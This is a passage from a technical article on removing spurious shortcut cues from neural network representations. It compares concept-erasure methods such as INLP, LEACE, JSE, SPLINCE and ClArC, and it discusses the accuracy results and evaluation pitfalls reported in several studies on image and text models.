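$$0.64\,a_1 - 0.48\,a_2 + 0.6 .$$

The projection has created a reverse shortcut: the head's score, which didn't depend on the cue before, now falls as the cue gets stronger. Projecting out $(0, 1)$ instead would have removed the cue and left the first coordinate at 5.

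*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) explains why developers are likely to get a slanted direction like this one. A probing classifier is trained to detect the cue in the activations. If the cue and the task are correlated, task features help it detect the cue. The paper proves that the classifier may use these features even when the cue's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

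Suppose a training set has four images, and the first coordinate of each is the task feature. Two images contain the cue, at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and two don't, at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The second coordinate alone separates the two groups perfectly, and the nearest images are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. But along $(1, 1)/\sqrt 2$, all four images are at a distance of 1.41. A support vector machine maximizes the distance to the nearest images, so it gives both coordinates equal weight. Logistic regression approaches the same solution if trained long enough. The task and the cue disagree in half of these images, but they agree in the two closest to the boundary based on the second coordinate alone, and Kumar and colleagues' proof needs a correlation only there.

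Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) makes the damage worse. It trains a probing classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats until a new classifier can no longer detect the cue. Kumar and colleagues show that the first projection can already mix task and cue features and that later projections can't undo this. With enough projections, the activations can shrink to zero.

In tests on text, INLP harmed classifiers that didn't use the cue it was meant to remove. They had been trained on examples in which the cue never varied, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the cue was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever the data used for INLP contained a correlation between negation and contradiction, accuracy eventually fell to the level of guessing. On two collections of tweets, with the writer's gender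 and race as cues, it fell below 60%.

Stopping earlier did not solve the problem. The researchers tested this on an artificial dataset where the cue agreed with the label in 80% of examples. When the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing the cue in a sentence shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the correction. These results also undermine the common test that treats a loss of accuracy after removing a concept as evidence that the model had been using it.

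### The smallest change that erases a cue

LEACE, the method of Belrose and colleagues, is designed to limit the damage. Of all linear corrections (with an added constant) that equalize the group averages, it changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance. For a cue with two states, their formula reduces to

$$r(a) = a - \frac{w\cdot(a-\mu)}{w\cdot d}\;d ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ holds the weights of a linear regression that predicts the cue. LEACE thus combines the two kinds of CAV. It measures the cue with a classifier's vector and removes it along the pattern.

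In the earlier example with $a = q\,(1,0) + n\,(1,1)$, where $q$ is the artifact and $n$ the amount of tissue, $w$ is $(1,-1)$ and $d$ is $(1,0)$. The result is $(n+\bar q,\ n)$, where $\bar q$ is the average of $q$. The artifact is gone, and both channels keep the full tissue signal. Projecting along $(1,0)$ would also equalize the averages, but it would make the first channel constant, which removes the tissue signal there.

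Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from the input to every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model. Its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL, a similar method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features. Removing random directions left the loss at 0.69. Both methods erase the same linear information, so the researchers attribute SAL's larger increase to damage to other features.

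However, the smallest change can still be a harmful one. Suppose the task feature $y$ and the cue $c$ are each either 1 or −1, both values are equally common, and the two agree in 90% of images. If the activations are $(y, c)$, the difference between the cue groups' averages is $(1.6, 2)$, because the groups also differ in the task feature. The regression detects the cue perfectly with $w = (0, 1)$, and LEACE gives

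$$r(a) = (y - 0.8\,c,\ 0).$$

The task signal shrinks from ±1 to ±0.2 for the common images, in which $y$ and $c$ agree, and grows to ±1.8 for the rare ones. With some noise in the activations, a classifier will now make most of its mistakes on the common images.

Deleting the second coordinate would give $(y, 0)$ and leave the task intact. But $y$ predicts the cue with 90% accuracy, so this correction would fail a test of linear erasure. When a valid feature predicts the cue, a developer can't make the cue undetectable without weakening that feature. Detecting the cue after a correction therefore doesn't prove that the artifact remains.

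### Results on birds and portraits

In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) tested several erasure methods on Waterbirds images, with the background as the cue, and on celebrity portraits, with gender as the cue for blond hair. The methods included RLACE, which trains a projection to defeat a probing classifier, and their own method, Joint Subspace Estimation (JSE). In each test, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, corrected the activations before its last layer, and fitted a new linear classifier to the corrected activations.

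The table gives worst-group accuracy on test images where the cue is uncorrelated with the class. The column headings give the share of training images in which the cue matched the class.

| Correction | Birds, 50% | Birds, 70% | Birds, 90% | Portraits, 50% | Portraits, 70% | Portraits, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 83.6% | 72.4% | 81.3% | 76.0% | 55.3% |
| INLP | 87.4% | 85.2% | 71.8% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 57.4% |
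| LEACE | 87.6% | 81.0% | 61.1% | 82.5% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| RLACE | 87.5% | 80.4% | 57.4% | 82.0% | 72.6% | 57.2% |
| JSE | 87.6% | 88.0% | 87.8% | 80.9% | 80.0% | 74.4% |

The erasure methods did no harm when there was no correlation. At 90% correlation, INLP, LEACE and RLACE all did worse than no correction on the bird images. They did slightly better than no correction on the portraits, though the gains for INLP and RLACE were only about as large as the standard error.

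The per-group accuracies match the $(y, c)$ example. With 90% correlation, the uncorrected bird classifier scored 98.4% and 92.0% on the two common combinations of bird and background, and 77.5% and 72.9% on the rare ones. LEACE reversed this gap, lowering accuracy to 61.1% and 78.6% on the common combinations and raising it to 91.1% and 95.4% on the rare ones.

The formula suggests fitting LEACE on balanced data or within one class. The cue groups in the $(y, c)$ example then differ by $(0, 2)$, and LEACE would leave $y$ unchanged. The same reasoning supports estimating a CAV within a single class. The evidence is also limited for color casts, because it comes from backgrounds, which are localized cues, and gender, which is partly localized.

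### Estimating the cue and the task together

JSE addresses Kumar and colleagues' criticism by training two linear classifiers at once, one for the cue and one for the task, and forcing their weight vectors to be perpendicular. In the $(y, c)$ example, the vectors would align with the two coordinate axes, so projecting out the cue's axis would preserve the task information.

One pair of vectors may not be enough, so Holstege and colleagues use two nested loops. The inner loop finds task directions and sets them aside, so that the next cue vector can't contain them. The outer loop removes cue directions one at a time. A direction counts as part of the cue only if it passes two statistical tests:

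- It predicts the cue better than always choosing the more common answer.
- It predicts the cue better than it predicts the task.

INLP applies only a version of the first test, so it can remove a direction that is mainly evidence for the task.

In the table, JSE's worst-group accuracy stayed almost constant on the birds but fell 6.5 points on the portraits as the correlation rose from 50% to 90%. The researchers suspect that JSE's estimates become noisier when few images break the correlation. On text from the contradiction task, JSE did no better than LEACE or RLACE, perhaps because fine-tuning had made the cue and the task overlap in the activations. The perpendicular constraint can't separate features that the network represents along overlapping directions.

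Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, take a different approach and keep the guarantee of linear erasure. Their method, SPLINCE (also called SPLICE), looks for a matrix $P$ with

$$P\,\text{cov}(a, c) = 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\text{cov}(a, y) = \text{cov}(a, y).$$

The first equation erases the cue, and the second preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the activations least.

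This keeps the task signal at a strength that an existing head can use, but it can't restore lost information. In the $(y, c)$ example, SPLINCE turns the first coordinate into $(y - 0.8c)/0.36$. Common images now have values of about ±0.56 and rare ones ±5, the same ratio as with LEACE. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if a developer fits a new linear classifier without regularization (a penalty on large weights), all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions.

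SPLINCE can therefore help only if the head stays frozen or the new classifier uses regularization. In tests with regularization on two text datasets, biographies and toxic comments, it beat LEACE and SAL when the correlation was strong. The paper's only image example is an illustration on the raw pixels of portraits, where SPLINCE removed smiles while emphasizing the areas around the eyes that reveal glasses.

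Researchers measured the factors by which a profession's stereotype and its factual gender (as in "waitress") changed the odds that a frozen language model's next word would be "he" rather than "she". In Llama 3 8B, LEACE and SPLINCE both nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, but SPLINCE kept more of the effect of factual gender. The factor for factual gender fell from 19.0 to 13.4 with SPLINCE and to 7.7 with LEACE. In Llama 2 7B, however, SPLINCE raised this factor from 15.7 to 24.3, so preserving a covariance does not necessarily preserve the model's behavior. SPLINCE also sometimes fails in middle layers.

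### Making CAVs perpendicular

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, apply a similar idea to CAVs for image models. They estimate many CAVs together and add the loss

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where each row of $C$ is one CAV. The entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosine similarities between the CAVs, so the loss is zero when all of them are perpendicular. The rest of the objective is the pattern formula's own loss, which keeps the vectors close to the concepts they should represent.

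In the $(y, c)$ example, the patterns for the task and the cue point along $(1, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. Rotating them apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular gives $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are the correct directions. But this works only if the true directions are perpendicular. If a tint shifts the activations partly along the direction of disease, a CAV perpendicular to disease will miss that part of the shift.

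The researchers tested the method with Projective ClArC on celebrity portraits. They added a timestamp to 40% of the blond portraits and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and a tenth of those without, so the two artifacts were correlated. Projecting out the ordinary CAV slightly improved a VGG-16's accuracy on images with a timestamp but substantially reduced it on clean ones. With the perpendicular CAV, the network did well on both, and that CAV's heatmap was more concentrated on the timestamp.

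This is direct evidence from an image model, though the timestamp is a localized cue. For the other concepts, Erogullari and colleagues mainly check how well each CAV separates images with the concept from images without it. Separation changed little on average, but even a badly aligned vector can separate images well. The method also needs labels for the concepts that overlap with the artifact, so it can't protect a sign of disease that nobody has labeled.

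### Cues that need several directions

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that LEACE removes at most one direction when there are two groups, because their averages give only one difference. With more groups, such as several hospitals, it can remove more. Belrose and colleagues erased information about 18 parts of speech from a language model by removing 17 directions. INLP had removed 360 directions after 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict parts of speech more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

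LEACE also works with a measured quantity, such as the amount of dye, but the guarantee then covers only linear predictors that minimize squared error. JSE doesn't need the number of directions in advance, because it uses tests to determine when to stop.

Removing each extra direction can also reduce accuracy, as it did with Bareeva and colleagues' bird classifiers, so a developer may have to choose between leaving a small trace of the cue and losing more valid information.

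### What later layers can recover

Equal averages don't prevent a nonlinear head from finding the cue. Suppose that after a correction one coordinate is always 0 in slides from one hospital, but is 1 or −1 equally often in slides from another. Both averages are 0. A head with the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, can compute

$$\max(0, a) + \max(0, -a) = |a| ,$$

and this identifies the hospital perfectly. Correcting the activations just before a linear last layer rules out this particular calculation, because that layer can't compute an absolute value.

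Researchers have also proposed nonlinear erasure, which relies on a kernel, a function that determines which nonlinear patterns a predictor can detect. Erasure designed for one kernel doesn't transfer well to others. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful information is infeasible unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

An alternative is to erase the cue at every layer. Correcting one layer changes the activations of all later ones, so Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE one layer at a time, starting with the first and passing the corrected activations to the next. This removes the linear trace of the cue at each layer before later layers can process it, but a nonlinear trace may remain.

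### Relearning the cue

Retraining the network can bring the cue back, even if only the last layer changes. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from a language model's representations of biographies, then used a classifier to predict each person's profession. They measured the gap between women and men in the share of people whose profession the classifier identified correctly. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, with an accuracy of 77.3%. Refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because LEACE equalizes the average representations of women's and men's biographies overall, but not within each profession.

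The ClArC methods that retrain the head freeze the earlier layers so that the cue can't move to a new direction. If those layers were trained too, updating the direction would account for that move, but the layers might instead learn to encode the cue nonlinearly. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training would lead to this.

Adversarial removal trains a probing classifier alongside the network, so it keeps adjusting as the network changes. The network learns to perform the task while making that classifier fail. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a representation that still contains the cue has a lower task loss than a clean one, even though the probing classifier is no more accurate on it. In their text experiments, adversarial training reduced reliance on negation words but didn't eliminate it, and it brought no significant improvement on the tweets.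 It also caused a classifier that had not relied on negation to start using it.

In Holstege and colleagues' image tests, an adversarial method applied to the last layer's activations also had little effect. With 90% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 70.2% on the birds and 57.0% on the portraits, within about two points of the uncorrected networks' accuracy.

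## How is a correction checked, and what did an independent comparison find?

Probing the activations can make a failed correction look successful or a successful one look failed, so a developer has to test the corrected network's predictions. The most direct test changes only the cue in each test image.

### Changing the cue in every image

To check a correction for a cue that can be absent, researchers compare the model's accuracy on test images with and without the cue. After correcting a ResNet-50 with Reactive ClArC, Pahde and colleagues measured 81% accuracy on clean chest X-rays and 76% on brightened ones. For skin lesions, accuracy was 87% on clean images and 60% on images with a black circle like the one some microscopes leave, so the correction worked less well for skin lesions than for X-rays.

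Stained slides have no clean version, but a program can recolor pink slides purple and purple slides pink. Accuracy may not change even if this swap affects many predictions. For example, if 10 of 100 predictions go from right to wrong and another 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same, although 20 predictions depended on the color. Counting the changed predictions shows this dependence and doesn't require knowing the correct class.

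*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) applies this test to networks that detect fluid around the lungs. The shortcut was the view, the position from which the X-ray was taken, and an image generator produced a version of every test image with the other view. The share of predictions that changed rose with the strength of the correlation in the training data. With ordinary random alterations as a control, the share stayed flat, so the networks were responding to the view rather than to editing in general.

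The result of a swap depends on the program that makes it. If the program matches only the average color, finer traces of the original hospital remain, and a network that relies on them will look better than it is. If the program damages the cells while changing the color, the network will look worse than it is. A network trained on recolored images may also have learned to ignore that program's edits, so the X-ray experiment used a different generator for the test than for training.

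### Counting on rare images

A developer who can't edit the cue has to find images that already break the correlation. Group accuracy uses such images, but its precision depends on how many there are. For a group of $n$ images and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At 70% accuracy, this is 1.1 percentage points with 1,700 images and 10 points with 21.

Another option is a test set with the correlation reversed, on which a network that uses only the stain color would score 2%. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) calls the reversed set the most informative of its three test sets. A reversed set needs even more of the rare images than a balanced set does.

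### Scores based on the CAV

The sensitivity test for which Kim and colleagues introduced CAVs is called TCAV. For each of $n$ images, the test takes the derivative of a class score along the CAV $v$ and records whether it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \nabla_a\tilde f(a_i)\cdot v > 0\,\}.$$

Pahde and colleagues report the TCAV score's distance from 0.5, $|\text{TCAV} - 0.5|$. If the network ignores the artifact and the derivatives are noise around zero, about half of them should be positive and the distance should be close to 0.

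Because TCAV uses only the sign of each derivative, it can't show how much a correction has reduced the network's sensitivity. If the derivative is 5 for 90% of images and −5 for the rest, and training shrinks them all to a thousandth of their size, TCAV is still 0.9. With a linear head, the derivative is the same for every image, so any nonzero derivative, however small, gives a TCAV of 0 or 1. Conversely, if the derivative is 5 for half the images and −5 for the other half, the distance from 0.5 is 0, although the artifact strongly affects the network's output for every image.

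In the two Reactive ClArC examples, the distance was 0.07 for the black circle and 0.30 for brightness. By this TCAV measure, the network was less sensitive to the circle than to brightness, yet the circle lowered accuracy by 27 points and brightness by only 5. Some of the circle's effect may come from covering useful skin, but the disagreement is a good reason not to rely on TCAV alone.

Any error in the CAV also affects the score, so a test that reuses the correction's vector would miss whatever part of the shortcut that vector left in place. A CAV can have such an error even when it separates concepts well. *SwordBench* (2026) found that, for animals that always appear on particular backgrounds, some linear classifiers separated the concepts perfectly, but removing their directions didn't necessarily give the largest gains in accuracy. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) describes a worst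 case, in which an attacker manipulates CAV-based explanations by interfering with the latent space.

### Heatmaps after a correction

For localized artifacts, Pahde and colleagues also measure how much of a heatmap's relevance falls inside the artifact's mask. They don't report this score for brightness because they consider brightness impossible to localize. A mask over the whole image would contain 100% of the relevance both before and after the correction.

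A heatmap can also look valid because the image doesn't contain the cue, even if the network uses the shortcut on other images, as Delzer and Bender point out. A developer would have to inspect many heatmaps before concluding that the network consistently avoids the shortcut.

### The comparison by Delzer and Bender

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 study is not fully independent of the group behind the ClArC methods, because Bender had developed one of the competing methods with Anders and other colleagues.

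They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on each of nine datasets, then applied every correction to the same network. Except for the follicles, each dataset has 800 training and 200 validation images and comes in two variants. The 1,000 stained-tissue images are distributed as follows.

| Variant | Healthy, first hospital | Healthy, second hospital | Cancerous, first hospital | Cancerous, second hospital |
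|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 490 | 10 | 10 | 490 |
| Asymmetric | 250 | 250 | 490 | 10 |

The symmetric variant is the two-hospital data from the earlier examples. In the asymmetric variant, the best rule based on color alone is right for 74% of the images, because the first hospital supplies many images of both classes. A network can reach 99% by classifying every slide from the second hospital as healthy and using the cells' appearance only for slides from the first. This rule gets three groups right and one wrong, for an average group accuracy of 75%. Training on the asymmetric variant therefore encourages the network to learn some valid features.

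The uncorrected networks fit this account fairly well. Their average group accuracy on test images was 55.3% for the symmetric variant and 75.4% for the asymmetric one. Validation accuracy for the symmetric variant had been 99.0%. Both networks had memorized the eight training images in each rare group, so their training accuracy was 100% in every group.

Delzer and Bender compared Projective and Right Reason ClArC with three other methods:

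- **Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR)** retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group.
- **Group DRO** (group distributionally robust optimization) trains the whole network with more weight on groups where its loss has been high.
- **Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD)** alters images until the network's prediction changes, then adds those whose class hasn't really changed to the training data with their original label.

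CFKD, the method Bender had helped develop, needs a teacher to judge the altered images. In practice this would be a human expert, but the study used a network trained on balanced data. CFKD therefore benefited from information that the other methods didn't have.

Both ClArC methods in the comparison included fine-tuning of the layers after the CAV, whereas Anders and colleagues used Projective ClArC without retraining.

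### Results for brightness and color

The next table gives average group accuracy, then worst group accuracy, in percent. In Squares, the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. All methods that need cue labels received the true labels.

| Correction | Squares, symmetric | Squares, asymmetric | Stained tissue, symmetric | Stained tissue, asymmetric |
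|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 / 1.8 | 68.1 / 12.0 | 55.3 / 9.2 | 75.4 / 42.1 |
| DFR | 52.1 / 4.8 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 81.8 / 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 61.3 / 50.3 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 81.0 / 75.6 |
| Projective ClArC | 78.6 / 37.3 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 |
| Right Reason ClArC | 79.6 / 53.6 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 75.1 / 54.9 |
| CFKD | 94.5 / 88.3 | 91.5 / 78.0 | 78.7 / 45.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |

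On the symmetric stained tissue, Right Reason ClArC did best on both measures, raising average group accuracy by 26 points and worst group accuracy from 9.2% to 68.7%. Projective ClArC raised the average by about 17 points, slightly less than Group DRO did, but its worst group accuracy was higher than Group DRO's.

The ranking changed on the asymmetric variant, although the images came from the same two hospitals. DFR, Projective ClArC and Group DRO all reached an average accuracy of 81 to 82%, and Group DRO had by far the highest worst-group accuracy. Right Reason ClArC raised worst-group accuracy by 12.8 points, but the average of the other three groups fell from 86.5% to 81.8%, which left the overall average slightly lower than before. CFKD didn't change the average and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender found its altered images plausible and couldn't determine why it failed.

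With 1,700 test images per group, sampling error in these averages is only about half a point. That figure doesn't include variation between training runs, which the study didn't measure.

DFR probably gained little on the symmetric variants because it had only eight images per group, and the network usually classified all 32 correctly before the retraining. The derivative of the usual classification loss with respect to a class score is the predicted probability minus the target. If the network already assigns an image to the right class with a probability of 0.999, the derivative for that class is only −0.001, so the last layer hardly changes. DFR normally uses images the network hasn't trained on, but Delzer and Bender gave every method the same data. Group DRO may have been limited in a similar way, because they applied it to networks that were already trained instead of using it from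 the start.

Projective ClArC was much faster than Right Reason ClArC. Its fine-tuning took at most 25 epochs, usually one or two minutes. Right Reason ClArC sometimes needed over 200 epochs, and each took 10 to 100% longer than an ordinary epoch.

### Results for the other cues

In the remaining datasets, the cue is a watermark for smiling, gender for blond hair, and size for a follicle's stage of growth. The table again gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

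| Correction | Watermark, symmetric | Watermark, asymmetric | Gender, symmetric | Gender, asymmetric | Follicle size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 / 7.3 | 59.4 / 1.0 | 72.7 / 38.2 | 76.2 / 40.6 | 72.5 / 48.1 |
| DFR | 57.5 / 34.1 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 82.7 / 70.8 |
| Group DRO | 56.3 / 4.8 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 79.2 / 66.7 |
| Projective ClArC | 65.9 / 27.6 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 76.6 / 66.7 |
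| Right Reason ClArC | 68.7 / 32.6 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 79.8 / 66.7 |
| CFKD | 79.6 / 51.2 | 86.6 / 84.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets. The benefit of Right Reason ClArC seems to depend more on how complex the cue is than on whether a mask could isolate it. The method raised the average by 24 to 29 points for background brightness and 17 to 21 for the watermark, but by only about 2 for gender, the most complex cue. The asymmetric stained tissue doesn't fit this pattern.

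DFR did well on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. But the follicle test set has only about 150 images, so small differences in that column mean little. For gender, the smallest test group has 165 images, which gives a standard error of almost 4 points.

### Labels from SpRAy

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with cue labels from SpRAy, which groups images by their attribution maps. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so they had to outline most clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots.

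Even then, they got no usable set of labels for either gender variant, the symmetric stained tissue, or one of the watermark variants. The study's text lists the symmetric watermark variant as the one that failed, but its tables include SpRAy labels and results for that variant and none for the asymmetric one, so the text is probably wrong.

On the symmetric stained tissue, SpRAy worked for the cancerous images but not for the healthy ones. A few slides from the pink hospital had a black bar across part of the image, and all of those in this sample were healthy. SpRAy grouped the healthy images by the bar instead of the color. In the gender dataset, it often grouped portraits by background color.

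SpRAy's labels for Squares were almost perfect. For the asymmetric stained tissue, it assigned 11 cancerous images to the rare hospital, and nine of them did come from it. Its labels for the healthy images were much less accurate, at 71.3% for one hospital and 64.5% for the other. The next table gives the results with these labels.

| Correction | Squares, symmetric | Squares, asymmetric | Watermark, symmetric | Stained tissue, asymmetric | Follicle size |
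|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFR | 52.1 / 5.0 | 68.8 / 45.2 | 54.0 / 18.8 | 77.5 / 57.5 | 76.1 / 66.7 |
| Group DRO | 64.2 / 49.0 | 76.8 / 56.0 | 59.6 / 40.8 | 77.0 / 38.6 | 73.5 / 59.3 |
| Projective ClArC | 76.1 / 39.7 | 76.2 / 32.2 | 64.6 / 34.6 | 76.5 / 32.2 | 78.3 / 66.7 |
| Right Reason ClArC | 86.8 / 75.2 | 90.4 / 73.8 | 57.0 / 12.6 | 75.8 / 34.7 | 68.8 / 45.8 |

On stained tissue, both ClArC methods lowered accuracy on the worst group compared with no correction. On the symmetric Squares, Right Reason ClArC did 7 points better on average than with the true labels. The two sets of labels were nearly identical, so the difference is mostly due to chance in choosing the final network.

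### Choosing a network with two images

Delzer and Bender chose the settings for each group-label method that gave the highest average group accuracy on the validation images. Except for the follicles, each rare group has only two validation images. Misclassifying one of those two images lowers the average by 12.5 points, whereas misclassifying one from a group of 98 lowers it by about 0.26 points.

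This makes it easy to pick a bad network by luck. A network that is right on 30% of images from each of the two rare groups has a $0.3^4 \approx 0.8\%$ chance of classifying all four rare validation images correctly. Projective ClArC has 13 possible layers, two classes from which to estimate the CAV, two types of CAV and three ways of summarizing the activations, which gives 156 combinations. If every combination produced a network with this 30% accuracy and the networks' errors were independent, there would be a 72% chance that at least one got a perfect score. A much better network, with 80% accuracy on both rare groups, would get all four right only 41% of the time. Real networks with similar settings make similar errors, so the example exaggerates the number of independent chances, but developers also choose when to stop training, which adds more chances.

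In several cases, the settings chosen on the validation images were not the best on the test images. For the asymmetric gender data, projection worked best at layer 1 on the validation images but at layer 6 on the test images. For the symmetric watermark data with SpRAy labels, the chosen Right Reason network reached 57.0%, although another of the top 20 candidates would have come close to the best result with true labels. Even on the follicles, which have more validation images, the search selected a CAV from a classifier for Projective ClArC. Using the pattern formula with otherwise identical settings would have raised the test average from 76.6% to 81.1%.

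The problem was smaller for simple cues. On the symmetric Squares dataset, validation scores were all too high, but higher validation scores generally went with higher test scores. Group DRO also gave steadier results than Right Reason ClArC, probably because the researchers tuned only one of its settings and so had fewer chances to pick a network that scored well by chance. CFKD avoids the need for group labels by using the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees that the class has changed.

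Right Reason ClArC was very sensitive to its settings, and good ones didn't transfer even between two variants of the same dataset. Delzer and Bender searched penalty strengths up to $10^7$, while the best values Dreyer and colleagues reported started at $10^8$. The penalty's scale depends on the network and the length of the CAV, so the ranges aren't directly comparable, but a wider search might have improved some results.

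### What the comparison leaves out

The study uses one uncorrected network per dataset, one architecture and only two-class tasks. Its only clearly non-localized cue is stain color. The stained test images come from the same two hospitals as the training images, so the study doesn't test how a corrected network would handle a third hospital's colors.

Delzer and Bender didn't include color, style or frequency augmentation in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether random stain changes would have done better than Right Reason ClArC on the same 800 images. The accuracies that Gao and colleagues report for stain augmentation don't settle this either, because Gao and colleagues used different training data and tested on data from a new hospital.

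Other comparisons cover parts of the question. Boland and colleagues tested four kinds of augmentation, Group DRO and their own method, which trains a network's intermediate layers using specialist teacher networks. The augmentations hid, blended or replaced parts of images, or rotated and flipped them, but none randomized color or style.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* compares methods that reserve separate parts of the latent space for the task and the cue. The two best methods, one of which also rebalanced the training data, improved on ordinary training by about 10% on digits whose correlation with writing style was reversed. The chest X-ray study compares several ways of enlarging the training set. Adding images with the view swapped reduced the networks' reliance on the view without making them worse at detecting fluid, but that experiment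 did not compare this approach with a latent correction.
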